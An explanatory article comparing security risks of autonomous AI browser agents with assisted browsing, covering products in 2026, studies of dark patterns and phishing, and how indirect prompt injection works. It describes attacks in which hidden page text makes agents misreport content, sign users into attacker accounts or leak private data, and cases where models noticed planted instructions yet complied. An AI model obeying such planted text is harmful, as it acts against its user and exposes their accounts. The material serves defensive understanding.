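# Security risks of autonomous AI browser agents compared with assisted human browsing

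## How does browsing with an AI assistant differ from handing the browser to an agent?

In 2025 several companies began selling web browsers built around large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the makers of established browsers added similar features. In assisted browsing, a person navigates and acts while the model reads pages and offers summaries, answers or drafts. With an autonomous browser agent, the user sets a goal and the agent navigates, clicks and types on web pages to reach it. A browser with such an agent built in, or added as an extension, is called an agentic browser.

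One product often includes both an assistant and an agent. Gemini in Chrome, Google's assistant for its own browser, summarises articles and answers questions for every Android user in the United States. Subscribers to two paid plans can also have it book parking or change a recurring order, as Dsilva explains in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026). Judging the risk therefore requires knowing not only which product someone uses, but also what the model is allowed to do at that moment and with which accounts.

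### From a side panel to a remote machine

The tools on offer in late 2026 form a range, and four questions place a tool on it.

| Mode | Who chooses the next page? | Who performs the action? | Whose login? | Who sees the result first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side panel on one page | The person | The person | The person's; the model reads what the signed-in page shows | The person, who has the page open |
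| Assistant across several tabs | The person | The person | The person's, on every site the tabs show | Usually the person, though the model may read a tab the person has barely looked at |
| Agent on logged-in sites | The model | The model, with some steps left to the person | The person's, through an open session or a saved password | The model, while the person can watch |
| Agent on a remote machine | The model | The model, with pauses for the person | The person's accounts, in separate sessions on the remote machine | The model; the person may be away |

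The simplest arrangement is a chat next to the page. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of a work dashboard open in the user's Chrome browser, where ChatGPT can explain a chart or compare this week's numbers with last week's. ChatGPT hasn't signed in to anything, but it can read data behind a login because the user's browser has already fetched the page. The same chat can also change the dashboard's filters, open a report or fill out a form, so a single request can move the user from the first row of the table to the third.

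When an assistant reads across tabs, the person still does the clicking, but the model takes in more content. Gemini in Chrome's side panel can use up to ten open tabs to answer a question, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*. Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge* gives the example of a user asking Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to compare the televisions in all open tabs and getting a side-by-side table. If one of those tabs is a mailbox, the user's emails and a stranger's shop page end up in the same model input.

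An agent working on logged-in sites takes over the use of the person's accounts as well as the clicking. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks on Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools, where the agent needs the browser session the user has already signed in to. Google's agent in Chrome, called auto browse, can also open new sessions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the user may let Google Password Manager sign Gemini in to a site without sharing the password with Gemini. This protects the password but does not by itself limit what the model can do once the account is open.

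The ChatGPT desktop app offers a halfway arrangement, a built-in browser in which the user and model see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser keeps its own state and does not use the user's Chrome profile. An agent working there can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to inside the app, far fewer than most people have open in their everyday browser.

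At the far end of the range, the browser runs on a separate computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser works this way, so a task can continue after the user has closed the laptop or turned off the phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser with its own cookies and sessions and no access to the open tabs, history or saved passwords on the user's device. When a site needs a login, the task pauses and the user enters the password in a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it. The session then stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

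In July 2026, OpenAI still limited its cloud browser to public pages. The browser accepted no credentials and completed no payments, and tasks that needed either stopped. OpenAI added sign-in in August. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes mixed results, with frozen panels and blocked logins on a Mac but fewer problems on an iPhone. After signing in to two sites on the phone, the reviewer could also use both sessions from the Mac. Running the browser remotely keeps the agent away from the user's logged-in sessions elsewhere, but it doesn't protect accounts the user has deliberately opened on the remote machine, where the agent may be working unsupervised.

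### How an agent works through a page

An agent reaches its goal by repeating a short cycle. Vardanyan, the founder of the agent company FillApp, describes the parts of this cycle in detail in *Building Browser Agents* (2025), written after a year of running such an agent on real accounts.

The cycle begins when the user types a goal in ordinary language. The agent's software then has three main ways to turn the current page into something the model can read. It can pass on the HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. This is complete but long. Vardanyan shows a form with one plain text box, for a weight in kilograms, that takes more than a hundred lines of HTML. The software can instead use the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. There, the same box takes a couple of lines, which give its role, label and reference number.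 Or the software can send a screenshot, which shows the layout much as a person would see it.

Accessibility trees and screenshots each give an agent an incomplete view of a page. Many sites leave buttons without labels, so the model can't tell from the tree what they do, and the tree can also fail to show that a dialog box is covering the page. Agents that use screenshots make mistakes on small, crowded targets. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas, then OpenAI's browser, on calendars whose day cells were 24 pixels wide. The agent often picked the wrong day and sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts. Vardanyan's own agent, which combines the tree and screenshots, completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tasks, compared with roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Those scores are a year old and models have improved since,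 but developers still have to choose between representations. The choice also affects security because HTML, for instance, can contain text that never appears on the person's screen.

Next, the software adds the observation to the interaction history, the record of instructions, observed pages and past actions that the agent carries from step to step. Some systems keep every snapshot in full, while others compress the record heavily because a long history slows the model down and makes it worse at identifying what matters on the page. Either way, the user's goal and text from strangers' websites are in the same record.

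The model uses that record to choose an action, which it writes as a tool call, a structured command to do something such as click a numbered element, type a phrase into it, scroll, or go to another address. Ordinary program code carries out the command. The software then captures the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task finished or pauses with a question for the user. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* also describes some web pages that provide their own tools, which ChatGPT can use in place of its regular browsing.

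The two kinds of browsing differ mainly in where the model's output goes. An assistant's output goes to a person, who may ignore it, while an agent's output goes to a program that executes it. The agent then chooses its next action based on the resulting page, so a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next, whether the model made the mistake on its own or an attacker caused it.

### One train ticket, bought both ways

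Suppose a traveller wants a seat from Leeds to London on Friday morning, for under £60.

In assisted browsing, a traveller buying a train ticket opens the railway company's site, enters the stations and date, and perhaps opens two other ticket sellers in separate tabs. The traveller then asks the assistant in the side panel which of the three has the cheapest refundable fare. The model reads the tabs and answers. It may be wrong, or one of the sellers may have misled it, but the traveller can check the fares in the tabs. The traveller then picks the train, enters a name and card number, accepts the conditions and pays. The model only reads and compares, and the traveller can overrule its answer.

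Now the same traveller gives the job to Chrome's auto browse feature. Google's instructions cover errands such as booking travel accommodation, and booking a train ticket would work the same way. The traveller types the request, and Gemini responds with a plan. The model, instead of the traveller, has decided what the request means, including what counts as "morning", and the traveller checks that interpretation before clicking to start.

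The agent also takes over the choice of website. Google states that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them, so the agent's choice also affects which company learns the traveller's name and plans. The agent works in its own tab. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) reports that the tab has a cursor icon and a glow around it, and that the side panel shows a running list of steps. In that tab, the model decides what to type into the search form, which day to click and which results to open. Unless the user's request already covers it, the model also decides whether saving £8 is worth taking a slower train, or whether a refundable fare matters.

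If the ticket seller requires an account, Gemini asks the traveller for permission before the password manager signs it in. The traveller may have to give permission only once, because Chrome keeps a list of sites where Gemini can sign in automatically, and a site stays on the list until the traveller removes it.

The user regains some control towards the end of a task. Google designed auto browse to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as submitting a web form, and to hand the task over to the user for others, such as accepting terms of service, creating an account or completing a payment. Google describes these as aims, and its list of possible mistakes includes making a purchase without the user's permission. The list also includes reporting an unfinished task as done, which suggests that the agent, rather than the user, now decides when a task is finished. Google still holds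 the user responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

So the traveller probably still makes the payment, but by then the model has chosen the seller, the train and the fare, and the traveller hasn't seen the alternatives. With the cloud browser, the traveller may see even less. By default it asks before visiting each new website, and OpenAI designed it to request confirmation before a booking or a payment. A user can relax the first control by letting ChatGPT vet addresses itself or by allowing every site, though OpenAI advises against allowing every site. A traveller who has done either and isn't watching may see nothing of the search until a request to confirm a particular train arrives on their phone.

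### Some security terms

Prompt injection is an attempt to make a language model do something unintended by feeding it instructions its user never gave. The kind that matters most for browsing is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it will treat the text as an instruction. The text may be invisible to the user but still readable by the model. In one of Google's examples, the text is an instruction for an agent to take private information from the user's emails and post it on a public website.

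A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it or take data out of it. For a side panel that summarises one page, those points are mainly the page and the panel's own software. An agent's attack surface also includes every other page it visits, the history it carries from page to page, the tools it can call and the accounts it can reach.

An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. The scheme is the first part of the address and shows details such as whether the connection is encrypted. The port is a number, usually omitted. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. A bank and a webmail service have different origins, and so do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the bank's site.

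Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing another origin's content. This lets a person keep a dubious download site open beside an online bank without the download site being able to read their bank balance. However, the policy doesn't restrict an agent that reads and clicks in both tabs, because the agent acts as the user rather than as a script from either site.

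### The products in late 2026

OpenAI released the ChatGPT Atlas browser for macOS in October 2025, with a sidebar for questions and an agent mode for paying users. In July 2026 it announced that it would discontinue Atlas, and it shut the browser down on 9 August. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the agentic functions would move into a new ChatGPT desktop "super app". In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI directed users to the desktop app and the ChatGPT extension for Chrome, and urged them to stop using Atlas because it might no longer receive security updates. Security research on Atlas from 2025 and early 2026 therefore concerns a discontinued browser, though its successors have much the same functions.

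Google has instead put its agent into the browser people already have. Auto browse launched in January 2026 for subscribers to Google's more expensive AI plans, and Google lists limits of 20 tasks a day on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra. On 3 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, calls the tool cloud-based. The model does run in the cloud, but the scrolling and clicking happen on the user's own device, as 9to5Google noted at the launch. This lets the agent work with the user's own sessions. Gemini Spark, a separate Google agent for everyday errands, gained access to Chrome in July. Coimbra and Dsilva write in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (2026) that it can work with logged-in accounts and saved passwords if the user permits it, and that it hands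 payments back to the user.

Microsoft retired Copilot Mode in Edge in May 2026 and built its functions, such as reading across tabs, into the ordinary browser. Edge's agent is a separate feature, Browse with Copilot, which Microsoft has been rolling out to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. Companies got a limited preview of agentic browsing, also in May, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an extension, Claude for Chrome, that works inside the user's existing browser sessions.

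Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, launched in July 2025 and is still a standalone browser. Perplexity updated the iPhone version as recently as October 2026 (Cubbins, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, 2026). Comet's agent became harder to access in September, when the company put browser control behind separate "Computer credits", and paying subscribers complained (Cubbins, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, 2026). At the end of November, Perplexity also faced a class action over whether the setting that controls Comet's access to a user's browsing history works (Chen, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, 2026).

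## What can go wrong when a person keeps control and the AI only helps?

A traveller who compares train fares in an AI side panel and then pays by hand can still be harmed. Someone may have tampered with the comparison or added a malicious link to it. The assistant may have sent a private page to its provider. A fake ticket site can steal a card number with no AI involved. Except for the loss of privacy, these harms occur only if the traveller believes something false and acts on it, so the protection human control provides depends on how often people stop before acting.

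### A summary that someone has tampered with

Hidden text on a page can make an AI summary mislead someone whom the page itself would not have misled. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes how, in March 2023, the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a personal web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. The security firm Trail of Bits has since done much the same to agentic browsers. In one case from its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a planted document led the assistant to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When the user asked for a summary of that document, the planted text made the assistant describe it as a guide to butterflies, so asking for a summary first would not have exposed the problem.

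How often planted instructions work depends partly on how the assistant's software passes it the page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected instructions that people had planted on real websites and tested them on 13 models summarising pages. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and smaller models complied most often. When the text came with the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of these instructions were copies of a few dozen crude templates, so an attacker who tailored the wording to one assistant could well succeed more often.

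A slanted summary changes what people think. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people in the United States four Amazon products and asked for ratings after the product description, after the AI summary and after the customer reviews. The researchers had reversed the opinions in some summaries, so that praise for a camera's picture quality became a complaint. Participants' opinions and willingness to buy shifted in the direction of the summary, and more so when it was negative. The summary had more influence on people who saw it before the reviews, though reading the reviews could undo the first impression. In some cases, participants rated the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more.

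The summary usually comes first in a side panel, and many people presumably ask for one to avoid reading the rest. They are harmed only if they skip the source and then buy, sign or pass something on because of the summary. The purchases in this experiment were imaginary, so it measured opinions rather than losses.

Few people seem to notice when an attack has distorted an AI's answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with manipulated assistants. In one task, similar to the traveller's, the assistant inflated a competitor's price to promote a particular transport company. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterwards whether anything had looked unusual. 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

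The attacks in that study were designed to work almost every time, so the 8.6% measures how often people catch a bad answer, not how often they'll get one. The paper also gives two different sizes for the disclaimer group, 101 and 183. A couple of the nine jobs let the assistant act by itself, but most ended in an answer that the participant had to judge, as in assisted browsing.

### A bad link or a bad step in the answer

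An assistant's answer can also direct the user to do something. Khodayari's team found one instruction, planted 1,262 times on a single host, meant to make the model send its user to a different website. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) explains that this is worse than an ordinary bad link because an address chosen by an attacker appears to come from the assistant.

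The person still has to click, miss the unfamiliar address, and then enter a password or run a downloaded file. Data from their other accounts stays where it is unless they move it themselves. In its account of a study of seven agentic browsers, the University of Washington points out that someone using a standard browser has to copy and paste a bank account number to get it onto another page.

These checks only help if the person is still suspicious. Li and colleagues argue that people judge an unexpected email by whether it's safe, but an assistant's work by whether it's finished. In one of their programming tasks, the assistant recommended a malicious software package. None of the IT professionals reported anything odd, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. The groups were small, so the difference may mean little, but expertise clearly didn't protect the professionals. The researchers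 believe the programmers checked the quality of the code but trusted the process that produced it.

A person who asks for a summary stays in control only if the model cannot open pages. Trail of Bits built a page that made an agentic browser open a login link when the user asked for a summary, which silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user could then have typed private information into that account. This attack belongs with the risks of agents because it caused an action rather than only changing an answer, even though the user thought they were only reading.

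### Private pages sent to the model's provider

The user's good judgement gives less protection here, because most assistants have to send a page to a server before the model can read it. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria et al., 2025) audited nine AI browser assistants by recording their network traffic on ten kinds of public website and ten kinds of private website. The researchers signed in to the private sites with their own accounts.

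The assistants often sent the full content of the page to their providers' servers, and sometimes what the user had typed into a form. This happened even on pages with health records or social security numbers. Some assistants also sent the user's prompts, or identifiers that could single out the user, to outside trackers such as Google Analytics. Several used what they collected to infer personal attributes such as age.

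An assistant can send a private page to its provider without any attacker being involved. The user only has to open the page with the assistant switched on, and sometimes doesn't even have to ask it anything, because Vekaria and colleagues found that page visits could trigger some assistants automatically. Further harm depends on what the provider, its partners or an intruder later does with the data, and by then the user has no say. In an article from UC Davis, Vekaria advises users to assume that an assistant used in a private space is collecting information there.

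An agent also has to read pages, so letting it do the browsing doesn't remove this exposure. With assisted browsing, though, the person can close the side panel before opening a medical record. The audit dates from 2025, and individual products may have changed their practices since.

### Phishing with no AI involved

A convincing fake page can trick a person into entering private information even without an AI assistant. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people ordinary web tasks on pages with a planted phishing link. Fifteen (38.5%) clicked the link and entered private information on the page it opened, although the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations.

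The information belonged to an invented person, so the participants had nothing to lose, which probably raised the rate. Knowing that they were in a study may have lowered it. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) says that people grow more suspicious when they expect phishing, so its researchers made their ten-email test look like a familiar mail program. Participants were still asked to decide whether each message was genuine, which people are not normally asked to do when reading their email.

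The 38.5% applies to people who were already busy with a task on a plausible website and came across one bad link there. It isn't the share of employees who would click on a phishing email in a normal week, which also depends on how many such emails get past the filters and how distracted people are when one arrives.

### People and agents on the same deceptive pages

Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to six agents. One was OpenAI's Operator, and the others ran on the open-source Browser Use framework with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airlines, health sites and government services, and combined each with six kinds of trick to make 234 pages. Every agent attempted all 234 pages and each person did six, so each percentage below is based on 39 attempts.

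| Trick | What counted as falling for it | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy with harmful instructions in the fine print | Differed for people and agents | 89.7% | 17.9–74.4% |
| Form field asking for irrelevant private data | Filling it in | 74.4% | 7.7–76.9% |
| Phishing link | Clicking it and entering private data | 38.5% | 0–38.5% |
| Paid membership switched on in advance | Leaving it on | 76.9% (35.9% in the paper's text) | 74.4–100% |
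| Emotional appeal to take a paid membership | Switching it on | 69.2% | 0–2.6% |
| Link that freezes the page | Clicking it more than twice | 10.3% | 0–17.9% |

On these figures, people were hardly safer than the agents. They filled in the irrelevant form field more often than five of the six agents did, and no agent did worse than people on the phishing link. But Operator, the most cautious agent, completed only 26% to 51% of its tasks, depending on the trick, while people completed all of theirs. An agent that abandons a flight booking halfway avoids any trick at the checkout but leaves the flight unbooked.

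The fine-print result used different definitions of failure for agents and people. An agent failed if it carried out the planted command, for example by opening a phishing page and entering private data there. A person failed by agreeing to the policy and then entering inappropriate data when prompted. Thirty-eight of the 39 people agreed to the policy, most likely without reading it, whereas the agents failed because they read it and followed the command in it.

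Later comparisons focus on dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as adding an unwanted extra to a shopping basket. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested 200 people and six agents on 600 generated pages and 100 archived real ones. The tricks worked on people in 31.0% of attempts on the generated pages and 33.4% on the real ones. They worked on agents more often, in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts on the generated pages and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted tricks into 55 live shopping and service websites. People fell for 32.5% of them and the five agents for 31.7% to 37.6%, with no statistically detectable difference between agents and people.

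Both teams tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models alone can't explain why one found a wide gap and the other found none. The difference is probably partly due to the tasks. Guo's team wrote instructions so specific that an agent had little to decide, while some of Cuvin's tasks asked for something like the "best" air fryer, so a sales claim could more easily influence the choice. Cuvin's team also used an agent's attempts to make the generated tricks harder, which may have biased those pages against agents, although the archived pages show a similar gap. Guo's team tested only 29 people, all regular online shoppers, with a median age of 25. That sample is too small and too uniform to establish that people and agents are equally easy to fool.

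All of these agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025 that stronger models have since replaced. The agents' rates are therefore out of date, while the human rates should stay relevant longer. More capable models weren't necessarily harder to trick at the time. When Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of one model family, the tricks worked on the smallest in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%.

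### What people notice, and what gets past them too

People are better than agents at noticing that something is out of place. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on 16 dark patterns. When an extra item appeared in the shopping cart, 70% of participants noticed and removed it. Agents sometimes noted the problem in their written reasoning but carried on, because they didn't understand removing the item to be part of their task.

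Experience with sales tactics also helps people. In Cuvin's generated pages, false signs of popularity misled people 17.7% of the time and agents between 60% and 94% of the time. One agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed a pop-up that urged it to buy an air fryer before stock ran out. With a larger reasoning budget, it closed the pop-up again but later treated it as a hint that the product was worth buying. One of Guo's human participants described closing pop-ups by instinct, even useful ones. On Guo's pages, however, agents resisted false popularity claims about as well as people did.

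Tricks that depend on going unnoticed usually work on both people and agents. Guo's participants missed hidden fees and similar information 82% of the time, and the agents missed them 85% to 92% of the time. The participants also fell for just over half of the preselected options and just over half of the confusingly worded choices. Tang and colleagues found that people left harmful defaults in place two-thirds of the time, though their percentages seem to be based on only about ten people per trick. Guo's and Tang's results on defaults both make the higher of Chen's two figures for the preselected membership look more plausible. If that figure is right, most of the evidence that people handle defaults much better than agents disappears. Tang's participants said they scanned for anything that stood out, which is a poor way to find deliberately hidden terms.

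The studies differ on how well emotional pressure works. It worked on 69% of the people in Chen's study but on only 15% in Guo's, and Tang's participants resisted shaming every time. Chen's participants were spending an invented person's money, which may have made them more willing to say yes, so the 69% figure is weak evidence that agents resist persuasion better than people.

People should have their clearest advantage over agents when instructions are hidden in text that only a model can read, because someone browsing without an assistant can't obey a sentence they never see. None of the four comparisons tested this. David Kohlbrenner, a co-senior author of the University of Washington study, says that agents remain open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for". But once an assistant has worked the hidden sentence into a summary, the person has only the summary to judge. The four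 comparisons didn't test that either, since their human participants either worked without an assistant or supervised an agent. The nearest measurement is the 8.6% from Li and colleagues, who had no group of agents facing the same tasks alone.

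## How can text on a web page take over an agent, and does it happen?

Text on a web page can redirect an agent because of the way the agent's model receives its input.

### One stream of text

At every step of a task, the agent's software sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request, the interaction history and the current page as one long sequence. The model predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the whole sequence, regardless of who wrote each part. Suppose the traveller from Leeds has asked for a ticket under £60, and someone has posted a review on the ticket seller's site claiming that the cheap fares have moved to another web address. The request and the review both influence the model's next command. If that command is to open the other address, the agent's software opens it.

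Developers can make an attack less likely to work by marking which text came from the user and training the model to give that text priority. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The marks are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and no mechanism forces the model to follow them as it was trained to do.

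A model may point out a planted instruction and still follow it. In the summarising trials by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models pointed out the planted instruction about a quarter of the time and small open models about 5% of the time. In six cases, a model pointed it out and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) traces the attack from the posted text to the agent's action. An attacker posts the text, the agent collects it with the rest of the page, the model treats it as part of the task, and the agent carries out the changed plan with all the access it has. The most effective texts were presented as help with the task rather than as orders to abandon it. These worked as intended 80% to 100% of the time, on agents that included OpenAI's Operator. The disguise suits vague requests because the model plans its own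 steps, so an extra one doesn't look out of place.

### From the chat box to the open web

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the typical attacker typed into an application built on a language model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who never uses the application. They argued that once a model takes in text from elsewhere and can call other programs, anyone who controls some of that text can affect the model's users remotely. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real systems, including Bing Chat.

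Their paper appeared in February 2023, a month before Narayanan's hidden text fooled the same chatbot, and it discussed future autonomous agents. Companies started selling agentic browsers more than two years later, with a weakness that was already public knowledge.

### Why the cure for older injection flaws doesn't carry over

Prompt injection resembles a much older flaw in websites. Many sites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. On a badly built site, an attacker can type SQL into a form field and the database will run it. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because developers have a complete fix. They send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input.

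That fix works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model processes all of its input the same way, so developers have no separate channel for the page's text. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a tricked model can do. Google took a similar view in April 2026, writing that nobody should expect to solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

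Trail of Bits finds the comparison more useful, likening attacks on agents to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's page, and cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. This doesn't really contradict David C. Browser makers never found a way to tell every hostile script from a harmless one, but they did limit what a script from one site could reach. The history of web security therefore offers ideas for containing a hijacked agent, though not a way to prevent the hijacking.

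David C's argument is about whether developers can guarantee that a model won't obey planted text, not how often a particular model does. Developers can greatly reduce that rate without ever reaching zero.

### More ways in, and more to take

An assistant in a side panel has the same weakness as an agent, but an attacker gets more chances against an agent and gains more from each success.

An agent reads more pages than an assistant does and picks many of them itself, so an attacker may be able to reach it just by ranking well in a search. Attacking someone who uses an assistant usually requires getting that person to open a page. The people behind one payment scam filled their page with search terms about a programming error, which made a coding agent more likely to land there while looking for a solution.

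People other than a page's owner can also put text on it. The attacker in Shapira's study can't run code or break into a website, and only has to post a comment or review, or buy an advert. An advert could target the customers of a particular bank. Trail of Bits sent its planted text as a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent followed the sender's instructions and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. Sticking to reputable sites therefore gives an agent's user only limited protection. An agent that works from screenshots can also be attacked through words inside an image, and one that uses both screenshots and page code can be attacked through either.

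How much an attacker can gain depends on where the agent runs. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's everyday browser has the user's logged-in sessions and the permissions the user has given to websites, such as camera access for video calls. It can sometimes use files on the computer too. An agent that starts a fresh browser on the same computer has no logins at first but may still reach the files. An agent on a remote machine can't reach those files and has only the logins the user enters there.

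An assistant's misleading answer still has to convince a person, who then has to take the harmful step. The study by Li and colleagues showed that people are poor at catching such answers, but an agent's software carries out a harmful command directly, possibly while the user is doing something else. Shapira and colleagues assumed that nobody supervises the agent during the task. That assumption fails at the moment of payment for products that ask for confirmation first, though it may hold for most of the earlier steps.

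Finally, an injection can still affect an agent after it leaves the page, because the page's text stays in the interaction history. The planted document about Yuri Gagarin relied on this by telling the model how to answer a request the user had not yet made. Similarly, text from an unimportant page early in a task could take effect later, on a site where the agent is logged in. False claims can last even longer if they get into a stored collection of documents that a model consults for future answers.

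### Which combinations cause harm

Having planted text in the model's input is not enough to steal anything. To work out what else an attacker needs, Trail of Bits divided an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones:

- The chat context is the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's side.
- Third-party servers are the machines that run the model, usually its provider's.
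- Browsing origins are the sites the user visits. Each one is a separate zone, with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages and documents.

Each of the agent's tools moves data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits identified four kinds of movement that can break the separation between zones.

| Data flow | From | To | Example of a tool that causes it |
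|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | External network | Chat context | Fetching a web page or reading an attached PDF |
| Context in | Browsing origins | Chat context, and usually on to the provider's servers | Reading a private page or the browsing history |
| Reverse context in | Chat context | Browsing origins | Logging the user in to a site |
| Context out | Chat context | External network | Opening a web address or clicking on a page |

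Injection alone can produce a false answer, as in the Gagarin example. Combined with "reverse context in", it lets an attacker interfere with the user's own browsing. In an earlier example, this combination made the agent silently sign its user in to the attacker's account. It could also fill someone's browsing history with visits to illegal sites.

An attacker who combines injection with context out can leak whatever is in the conversation. That may be fairly harmless, such as the user's name, unless the conversation already contains something private. The combination is most serious when context in is added, because the agent can then fetch private data before sending it away. Trail of Bits used all three to take data from other sites where the user was logged in, and to pass on a user's location, which the agent had inferred from personalised search results.

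A side panel that can only display text lacks "context out", a way to send information to an attacker. It may read a stranger's page and a private mailbox together, and it sends both to the model's provider, but the attacker receives nothing unless the person follows a link or copies something out. An agent nearly always has context out, because it can't browse without a tool that makes web requests. Trail of Bits counts any such tool as context out, even a restricted one, because the request itself can carry information.

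Designers therefore have to stop the attack at another step, for instance by keeping the agent out of private accounts. OpenAI's cloud browser worked this way before it accepted logins, but the restriction ruled out many of the tasks people want an agent for.

Trail of Bits carried out these attacks on real products, but it didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Users therefore can't tell from its report whether their browser was affected or whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

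### What people have planted on live pages

Most of the attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations. Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections that other people had put on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, checking 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove pages such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searching two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

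Their classification by purpose, in which one text can have several, shows that most of these people weren't trying to rob anybody.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | A demand for random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | A ban on training models on the page |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | A request that only a machine would follow |
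| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | An unrelated task |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | A demand for praise or a citation |
| Stealing information | 13 | A request for secrets or the system's own instructions |

Site operators had written 78% of the injections. Only 1.4% came from comments and other user posts, the route that worries researchers most. That share may be low partly because the source, Common Crawl, misses most social media and everything behind a login. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. These injections seem to target programs that collect web pages in bulk, and an agent working from the visible page or its code would probably never receive them.

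The injections also tend to stay in place. The team found archived copies of some pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. By Khodayari's figures, roughly one archived page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that opened 50 random pages a day would find one about every seven years, most likely a prank or a copyright notice. But agents don't open pages at random, and attackers can target the searches an agent is likely to make. The scan also missed unusual wording, most text in other languages, words inside images, and injections shown only to AI visitors, so its figure is a lower bound, and it's hard to say how much higher the true rate is.

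Google also searched Common Crawl and reported a similar mixture in April 2026: pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. The attackers had not adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Tests based on real injections, such as the BrowseSafe++ collection, may therefore give quite different results from tests based on attacks that researchers wrote.

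The number of malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or a great many.

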